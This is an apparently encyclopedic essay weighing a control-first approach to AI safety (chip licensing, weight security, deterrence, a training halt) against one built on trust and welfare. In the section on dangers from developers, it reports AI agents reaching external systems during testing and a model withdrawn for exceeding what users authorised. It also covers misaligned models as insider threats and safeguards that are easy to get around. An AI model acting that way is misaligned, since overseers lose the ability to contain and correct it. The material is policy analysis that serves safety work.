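# Whether a safe transition to advanced AI requires institutional trust and social welfare

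## What does it mean to say that a safe AI transition needs trust and welfare?

The transition to advanced AI is the period when companies and governments build AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most cognitive work, including AI research, and those systems spread and change the economy and the state. Strategists disagree about what would make that period safe. On the control-first view, the main task is to secure the AI models and the chips they run on, which governments and companies can do without wider social reform. On the social-foundations view, a safe transition also requires institutions that people trust, protection against economic loss, or both. Many people hold positions in between. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether voters will support strict controls while they are losing their jobs, and partly about what "safe" means.

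### The technology and where it stands

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training a capable model and running it for many users takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Most leading American developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gave an example in the Council's podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026). Attackers in Mexico used models from Anthropic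 and OpenAI to steal personal data until the two companies cut them off. Nobody could have cut off their access if they had been running an open-weight model.

AI development in late 2026 is fast. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models, none of them open-weight, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its new models, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk scale, and "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of further AI. OpenAI had never before released a model rated "High" for self-improvement to outside users, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The company had scrapped the preceding version in September, partly because it did not stay well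 enough within what its users had authorised. It had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Use is growing as well. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a study of the company's own business customers, found that weekly requests to its frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user between April and November, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. The "High" rating for self-improvement does not make GPT-6.2 Astra advanced AI in the sense above, because it covers only one line of work, although that is the line of work the definition singles out.

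### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a transition safe may mean that it passes without catastrophe: nobody uses AI to release an engineered virus or bring down a power grid, and no AI system escapes human control. They may mean that no small group uses AI to seize power. Or they may mean that politics and the economy remain stable during the transition.

Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) covers all three meanings. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts the ways AI could turn out very badly into categories. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control fit the first meaning. Concentration of power among a few people fits the second, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states fits it more loosely. His last category, the "hot mess", covers bad outcomes with no single cause and is closest to the third meaning. He guesses that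 if the transition goes badly, it will be in this way.

In his illustration, large job losses, which people blame on AI rightly or wrongly, turn the public against it. Data-centre construction slows, compute runs short, and companies reserve what they have for their most profitable clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the laboratories and the security services still use the best ones. China closes off its own research and starts a secret programme. Each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

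Barak offers this only as a rough outline. Nobody has tested whether each step would lead to the next, and in several cases it might not. But the outline shows a connection that is easy to miss when the three meanings are considered separately. Every step before the last is a failure only in the third sense, and the last is a catastrophe in the first sense. Someone who cares only about catastrophe may therefore still have to care about unemployment, if each step is likely enough to lead to the next.

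### Trust and the things people confuse with it

Mallaby wants the United States to set up a federal authority that would test frontier models, the most capable of their day, before release. Testing would be compulsory, much as the Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before a company may sell it. If most citizens expected this agency to act competently and fairly, they would have institutional trust in it. But if its testers missed half of the dangerous abilities they were looking for, the agency would not be trustworthy, because it would not deserve that trust. The trust would then do harm, since nobody would think to check the results. The agency could also become trustworthy but lack trust, for example if it hired excellent testers after a scandal and the public no longer believed them.

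Legitimacy is acceptance that a body has the right to decide. A company whose model the agency blocks may think the decision foolish but obey because an elected legislature gave the agency that power. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. An agency with a clear mandate and a good reputation but only twelve inspectors has very little of it. Social welfare is public protection against loss of income, together with access to basic services. It includes unemployment insurance, cash transfers, health care and retraining. Better testing cannot provide this support to a call-centre worker who loses her job to a model, because the model can pass every test and still replace her.

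A state can have the capacity to control dangerous AI without being trustworthy, as an episode in 2026 illustrates. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. By Mallaby's account, the Trump administration objected to Anthropic supplying it to foreigners, and Anthropic switched it off for every user. OpenAI also had a powerful hacking model but received no such instruction. The state was able to get a dangerous model withdrawn within days, but Mallaby questions its trustworthiness because he thinks officials improvised the policy and applied it arbitrarily.

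The distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters for the social-foundations view because the remedies differ. A good publicity campaign might be enough if a safe transition needs only trust, but if it needs trustworthiness, someone has to reform the institutions. Barak takes the second view of the AI industry. He rejects a campaign to improve AI's image and thinks opinion will shift only if people see real benefits and someone addresses their fears about jobs.

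### Control, distribution and the trilemma

A measure that makes the transition safer in one sense can make it less safe in another. Barak places such measures on an axis from control to distribution. Fear of misuse is a reason for control, which means letting only governments and approved parties use the best models, keeping AI research secret, and restricting open-weight models. Fear of a power grab is a reason for distribution, which means wide access to AI and openness about what governments and laboratories do with it. Barak expects neither extreme to end well. He accepts narrow restrictions that address measurable risks, and he worries most about measures that would reserve advanced AI for a select few. The control-first view therefore faces an objection on safety grounds, since the people who control AI may use it to seize power.

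"Distribution" on this axis means access to AI and to information about it. Barak also wants the economic gains spread widely, but that is a separate matter, since a government could hand out money generously without giving people access to the models, or do the opposite.

Mallaby divides the problem by goals. He and Sebastian Elbaum, a colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, set out their version in "The AI Trilemma", published in Foreign Affairs in February 2026. In Mallaby's summary, American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, keep innovation alive and calm an anxious public. These goals correspond roughly to national, economic and societal security, and pursuing one can damage another. For example, more data centres would support both growth and military strength, but many voters detest them.

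Mallaby also separates two national security concerns: rivalry with China and proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to criminals, terrorists and rogue states. He argues that Washington thinks a great deal about the rivalry and hardly at all about proliferation. He puts Chinese developers about eight months behind the American frontier and expects that, if current trends continue, one of them will publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos. To prevent that, he would lift some American restrictions on chip exports in return for a joint agreement with Beijing. In his interview in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), published in September, he again argues that regulation is urgent.

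On the societal side, he argues that a small economic shock can have large political effects. Competition from Chinese imports after 2001 eliminated about two million American jobs over twelve years, a small number for such a large labour market, but he thinks it turned American politics against open trade. He would therefore act before AI does much damage to employment. His recommendations include wage insurance, under which the government covers part of the lost income when a laid-off worker has to take a worse-paid job, and a shift of taxes from labour to capital, so that firms replace workers a little more slowly. He sees no downside to such measures. That is hard to reconcile with his own trilemma, because he also believes that the country that puts AI to work throughout its economy may win the AI race, and a tax meant to slow replacement would also slow some of that adoption. This drawback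 may be small and worth accepting.

Mallaby's triangle includes the public mainly as a source of anxiety that leaders must manage. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) proposes a rival trilemma with democracy as one corner. It criticizes Washington for tying itself to a handful of firms that answer to shareholders, not citizens. That criticism would still apply even if the government calmed the public completely.

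### Four claims of necessity

The claim that a safe transition *requires* trust or welfare is a strong one. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, sufficient if it guarantees the outcome, and merely helpful if it improves the odds. Fuel, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, while dry weather is helpful. Much of the writing in favour of the social-foundations view supports only the claim that trust and welfare are helpful. Barak, for instance, holds that a "hot mess" becomes much more likely if most people bear the pain while a few enjoy the gains. That makes shared gains helpful, perhaps very helpful, but a transition might still go well without them. Since nobody could prove strict necessity for an event without precedent, a reasonable standard is that failure would be very likely without the condition, in circumstances that people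 can actually expect.

There are four ways in which trust or welfare could meet that standard.

1. **Adoption.** Governments may be unable to get controls accepted in the first place unless people trust those who will run them or know that they will not bear the cost. Mallaby thinks the design of a testing regime is simple and that political will is what has been missing. The Mythos episode counts against the claim in its plainest form, since a government with almost no groundwork in place imposed a control out of alarm. What may still need trust is a set of rules that is general, consistent and acceptable to other countries.

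2. **Durability.** Controls have to stay in force for as long as the danger lasts. The Biden administration's safety arrangements did not outlive a change of president. Barak fears wild swings between broad deployment and restrictions born of popular backlash. Welfare comes in here because people who have lost their livelihoods may vote for upheaval. But the direction of their anger is an open question. Dislike of AI is common among voters of both American parties, as Barak observes, and angry voters might well demand stricter controls. The claim needs a reason to think that they would weaken the controls that matter.

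3. **Residual harm.** Some dangerous uses will get past any control. Barak regards a model's refusal to answer questions about biological weapons as a way to buy time for other defences. If an engineered disease does spread, the number of deaths will depend partly on whether people follow official advice and can afford to stay at home, and that is where trust and welfare might each make a difference.

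4. **Meaning.** A transition without trustworthy institutions or without protection for those who lose by it might not deserve the name "safe", even if no disaster followed. The essay *Alignment is not enough* argues for something close to this with an imaginary company, Onus. Onus has built an AI that can do any economically valuable computer work about as well as a person, and the AI is aligned, which means that it does what Onus intends and has no dangerous aims of its own. The essay holds that Onus should nevertheless hand control to a more democratically legitimate body, because nobody elected its shareholders to decide the future of humanity. One suggestion is a council of states that could use the AI only by unanimous agreement, with each member holding part of a secret key. Planning would have to begin before the AI exists, since a rival might be only months behind.

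The first three claims are causal, and evidence from arms control, pandemics, labour markets and welfare programmes bears on them. The fourth is about values and how to use the word "safety". Evidence can show whether a given future would contain legitimate institutions or decent provision, but not whether these should count as part of safety. A supporter of the control-first view can accept the fourth claim, agree that a world under Onus would be unjust, and still maintain that securing models and compute is enough to prevent catastrophe. The first three claims therefore need their own evidence and cannot be inferred from the fourth.

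Each of the four claims also needs to be assessed separately for trust and for welfare, because a government can pay generous benefits when few people believe it, or offer very little when most people do. Trust seems to matter most where many people must act quickly on official advice, and welfare where losses build up over years. Even if trust saved lives in a pandemic, that would not be evidence for wage insurance.

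## How would control of models and chips keep the transition safe?

The control-first view starts from a fact about the AI industry: nobody can build a frontier model in a garage. It takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to house them and a great deal of money, so only a few companies can do it. Supporters of the view argue that governments can prevent a catastrophe by supervising those companies closely, whatever citizens think of their institutions and however badly workers fare. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

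1. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe needs scarce inputs, namely advanced chips in large numbers and the weights of a very capable model.
2. Only a few companies and states hold these inputs.
3. Governments can supervise so few holders without the consent or cooperation of the wider public.
4. Holders under supervision will not cause the catastrophe themselves, whether through malice, carelessness or loss of control over their own systems.
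5. Governments can therefore prevent a catastrophe without social reform.

The argument fails without the premise that supervised holders are safe, which is easy to leave out, but it depends most on the inputs being scarce. If someone could train a dangerous model on a home computer, there would be millions of holders instead of a few, and supervising them would mean monitoring what people do on their own machines. A government would need wide consent or a great deal of coercion to do that. It is more debatable whether governments can supervise a few companies without such consent, but that question only matters while the inputs stay scarce.

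### From the chip to the customer

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the trade in nuclear goods. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three. The scale of training further limits the number of companies involved. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A training run of that size would take tens of millions of chips, as much power as a city of a million people uses, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He concludes that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. He acknowledges that his case would be undermined if more compute stopped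 producing better models, if companies could not concentrate so much electricity, or if better algorithms and training spread across many sites made giant data centres unnecessary.

Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared stock. They would find chips missing if, for example, a buyer in Singapore had secretly sent its chips to China.

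Hendrycks and colleagues expect features on the chips themselves to reduce smuggling but not end it. A chip can estimate its location from the time signals take to travel between it and several known points. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is enough to identify the country. New firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could also make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation.

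Large training runs are also hard to hide, because the data centres are visible from satellites. Belfield would begin by making companies notify the government before a large run. Later they would have to submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do, and eventually they might have to wait for approval. Since developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, regulators use the amount of training compute as a rough proxy for its abilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. To look for secret runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared run might not answer in time. The challenges would not reveal what the chip was working on. A company that refused to take part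 would lose access to advanced chips.

These measures would achieve little if a thief could copy the finished model. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, but a thief with the weights would pay only to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the source of these figures, is a report by the American research organisation RAND that sorts defences into five levels according to the attackers they can probably stop. A company at level 3 can stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. At level 4 it can stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. At level 5 it could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

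RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and Belfield wrote that year that no company had reached even level 3. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

In March 2026 a non-profit task force with advisers from the leading laboratories published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the requirements for level 5. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to a billion dollars to spend. The computers that hold the weights would sit in a separate enclave on a network with no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on the line out of the enclave would slow a theft even if every other defence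 failed. For example, one terabyte of weights would take about three months to pass through a one-megabit-per-second line. The task force wants to make level 5 available to laboratories by 2028 or 2029. It does not yet know whether companies can vet their own staff well enough without government help.

The methods that make models better are harder to guard than model weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), these methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A rival who learns them still needs chips but may need fewer, which weakens the scarcity premise without overturning it.

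The next control is on access, because a paying customer can misuse a model even if its weights are guarded. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are. A virologist who proves her identity and purpose could then get answers that an anonymous user could not, and the developer could cut her off if she abused them. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the technical safeguards as fairly robust and mention systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues disagree in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where they say they think the safeguards of frontier models are still relatively easy to get around. If Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are right, identity checks matter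 more, because a company that knows its customers can at least trace and exclude the abusers.

Governments could also test a model before release. Much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is secret, so state testers can look for dangers that a company's own staff may not recognise. Belfield would eventually let regulators withhold permission to release a model that failed the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues want compulsory tests but prefer liability to licences, because most agencies lack the expertise to keep up with changing safeguards. They would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its system to cause great harm.

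### Three strategies

Strategists who rely on these controls disagree about who should build the most capable AI and what should restrain everyone else.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his version in 2024 as *Situational Awareness*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) draws on his ideas and those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a scenario it calls the US National Project. In this scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI before its rivals and uses its lead to gain control of AI development worldwide. A single authority could then impose the same safeguards everywhere and keep the technology from terrorists. But the government would have to keep its lead, avoid war with the countries that were losing, control its own AI and not turn into a dictatorship.

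Safety would therefore depend heavily on the project's internal checks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but proposes ways to make such a project safer. These include a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to stop the training of a new model, rules for emergency pauses, auditors inside the project, and a channel for engineers to challenge decisions anonymously.

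Hendrycks and colleagues reject the national project because they expect China to sabotage it before it could succeed. They instead propose a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. They call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Nonproliferation means using the controls on chips, weights and access to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness means building national strength, for instance by making advanced chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan.

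This strategy calls for less secrecy than the SL5 task force wants. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights against well-funded terrorists but not against the most capable states. They argue that stronger protection could take years and would drive out many of the Chinese researchers American companies depend on. It would also raise the risk of escalation, since sabotage can deter a rival only if it remains possible. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while still letting other governments see in and interfere. It is hard to know in advance whether such a balance would last.

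Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They believe that nobody knows how to control it and that building it too early could lead to human extinction. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so the ban would cover new runs smaller than some that companies have already completed. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

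The coalition would also ban some AI research, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, within three years a single H100 chip could do what now takes 16, so limits on chips would not last without legal limits on research. The computation needed can also drop suddenly, as it did when the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold.

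Preserving it would mean supervising more people. The coalition would have to watch not only a few giant companies but also the owners of quite small clusters of chips and the people with the skills for the banned research, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. This group would still be a small part of the population, but it would be much larger than five to ten companies, which weakens the claim that governments can do without wider consent. The two powers would rely on inspections because they do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for an agreement.

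Barnett and Scher rated these approaches, and light regulation of private companies, on four risks. One of these, "lock-in", is the danger that a harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Deterrence by threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
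| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the judgements of two men who work at MIRI and favour a halt. Scher also helped write the draft agreement, so their high score for the halt is unsurprising. Their ratings for lock-in are more telling, because they give no approach a low one, including their own. Barak's worry that those who control AI may use it to take power therefore applies to some degree even to a halt, which its supporters consider the safest strategy.

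### What control leaves to politics

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment. They do not present control as a permanent answer. How much time policymakers would have depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with the frontier.

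They also think a state must remain politically stable while machines take over much of its work. They doubt that retraining will be enough if AI improves faster than workers can learn new skills. They think existing safety nets, designed for temporary unemployment or trouble in one sector, are poorly equipped for job losses in many industries at once. They suggest taxing AI services and returning some of the money to the public. Because a later government could stop the payments, they would also give each citizen control over a share of the country's compute, to use or rent out.

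These proposals appear under competitiveness rather than the prevention of catastrophe, so a supporter of the control-first view could accept them all and still regard welfare as a matter of national strength, not safety. The deterrence part of the strategy makes it difficult to separate welfare from safety, because it requires governments to act rationally, understand one another's threats and respond to them predictably for as long as the standoff lasts. Mass unemployment and unrest may make this harder for a government to do. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this connection, and whether job losses would have such an effect is an empirical question. If they would, the strategy depends on social welfare more than its structure suggests.

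### The controls in late 2026

Governments and companies have put only parts of this system into practice. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but Hendrycks and colleagues judged in 2025 that these restrictions needed more thorough records and stronger enforcement.

Organisations are also adopting AI faster than they are learning to secure it, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It also concludes that the laboratories face attacks by states which no company can repel alone. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from the recommendations. The main finding is still plausible,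 because the SL5 task force does not expect the highest level of protection to be available before 2028.

Restrictions on the most capable models are decided case by case. Anthropic withdrew Mythos, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its "Critical" rating. Compulsory federal testing before release remains a proposal. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to share their test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

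### When the danger comes from the developer

The events of 2026 cast the most doubt on the premise that supervised holders are safe. In several cases, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, reached external computer systems while their developers were testing them. None of these agents had been stolen by criminals or built by a rogue state.

The cases are consistent with chips being scarce and frontier developers being few. Concentration may even help, because a government knows which companies to call and a company can halt work on its own systems, as OpenAI did when it paused training. But chip licences and security for model weights are meant to keep models away from unauthorized people, so they offer no protection when a model acts outside the limits set by the people authorized to have it.

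A supporter of the control-first view can reply that developers need controls on the models themselves. Thiergart and colleagues already count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. They expect many defences against spies to work against such a model too, though their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues want detailed limits on what an agent may do, and studies of how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on. Hendrycks and colleagues would cut off a model's outside connections, monitor its behaviour and train it to have safer aims, but they consider existing methods for shaping those aims only moderately dependable. They also warn that safety work uses compute that a developer in a race would rather use to make its models more capable.

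This reply deals with part of the problem, since better controls might have kept the agents inside their tests and wage insurance would not have. But someone has to make sure that developers apply those controls when a rival is close behind, and a company that checks only itself has reasons to overlook a failure. The few supervised actors are safe only if they and their inspectors are competent and honest. A small number of institutions must therefore be trustworthy, though that alone does not require the public to trust them. For them to be trustworthy, an engineer who sees an agent leave its test environment must be able to report it without risking her job. Hastings-Woodhouse designed her dissent channel for a government project, but private laboratories could adopt one too.

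## How much time does control buy, and what has to be done with it?

Even if every supervised developer were competent and honest, control of models and chips would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because achieving the same capability takes fewer chips each year. The value of control therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and whether hospitals, electricity companies and governments can prepare in that time.

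### Why capabilities spread

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed level of capability in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Officials can supervise the frontier if they keep watching a few large data centres. It is harder to keep terrorists from getting a particular capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

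*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the falling cost of training AI models. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, which implies the cost fell by a factor of slightly more than three each year.

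Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years it will be $100 million divided by *r*ᵗ. The table shows the cost if it falls threefold each year, which is close to the rate for GPT-3, and if it falls sixfold, which might happen if chips became cheaper while training methods improved.

| Years after the first training run | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
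|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |

A developer with $10 million to spend would have to wait about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either rate will hold, but even at the slower one, many more companies could afford the model in a few years.

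Terrorists could download the model as soon as any developer published its weights, so they would not have to train it themselves. Running a published model can be very cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated company network. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Most attackers would therefore have to wait only until one developer trained such a model and published it, which may happen long before training becomes cheap.

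A published model can also become more capable without further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements non-model gains. Some come from giving a model more computing time for each answer. With one new method of this kind, a small open-weight model from Alibaba performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Others come from the software around a model, which may give it tools or divide a task among several copies. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system of this sort around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it for cyber-espionage. Assets that few people have access to, such as unpublished data on pathogens, can add further abilities.

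Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what people can achieve, since most impressive demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier. They agree that controls on the model remain important, but argue that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require the best model. Non-model gains also make it harder to measure how much time control provides, because a test on the day of release can miss a danger that emerges months later, when nobody can recall the weights.

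### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It combined results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Epoch counted an open-weight model as level with an older rival if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the simulations used to allow for uncertainty in the scores. Requiring a higher score outright would have raised the estimate to six months. The true gap may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

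AISI measured hacking ability with its own tests. It gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for people with little knowledge of cybersecurity and others for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also gave them a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released in most of 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, though a long attack is closer to what a criminal would attempt.

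Newer measurements show no clear trend. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, six to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Raschka did not measure hacking separately, so his figures do not contradict Barry's. The estimates for 2026 range from about three to seven months, with hacking towards the longer end.

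An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They gave Kimi K3, an earlier version of Raschka's leading open-weight model, 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind. But Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break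 into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen defences against it. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. She presents these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

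A hospital network might learn that attackers will be able to exploit its old software in six months. If a patch exists, the network can install it within days. If it has to replace the software, it may need to wait for the next annual budget, choose a supplier and install the new system one hospital at a time. Eighteen months would be optimistic. An electricity company may also need its regulator's permission to charge customers for the work. A legislature may not be in session when it needs to act. The one in Texas, for example, normally meets only every other year. These are illustrations, not measured averages, and all three institutions can move faster in an emergency.

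If the hospital needs 18 months and the lag is six months, it has to start work a year before the capability appears at the frontier. Toner would therefore lengthen the buffer at both ends. Limited restrictions can delay a capability's wide availability, and better forecasting can help people start preparing earlier. To improve forecasts, companies can run trials that measure how much a model helps novices with the steps needed to make a biological weapon. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the verge of giving meaningful help.

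Toner does not claim that this will always work. Several threats might arrive at once, or defenders might find it too hard to change how infrastructure companies operate. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide what to do during the buffer. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to others, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Controls on chips, weights and access work on the first two steps. Adaptation, as they use the term, leaves those steps unchanged and tries to prevent or reduce the damage later. It can *avoid* harm by making dangerous use harder or less attractive, *defend* against it by making that use less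 likely to succeed, or *remedy* it by limiting the damage if the use does succeed.

A government might avoid harm from cyberattacks on hospitals by working with other countries to catch and prosecute hackers. A hospital might defend itself by using AI to find and fix flaws in its systems and by sharing warnings with other hospitals. To remedy the harm from an attack, it could keep backup power and paper procedures so that treatment continues, and a compensation scheme could spread the cost. None of these measures depends on which model the attacker used or where that model came from.

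Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt. A resilient society can repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked as AI changes. Knowing about a risk is not enough. Governments took decades to act on what people already knew about smoking. Bernardi and colleagues identify shared understanding, capable institutions and international coordination as the main requirements for action.

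### One chokepoint or many defences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, go further than Toner in doubting the value of control. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat nonproliferation, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and eventually the publication of research, with each step restricting people who had done nothing wrong.

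Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of computer security. When viruses and worms began to spread over the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and distributed fixes faster. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. For years, people have been able to download free automated tools that find flaws far better than any unaided person. These tools have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

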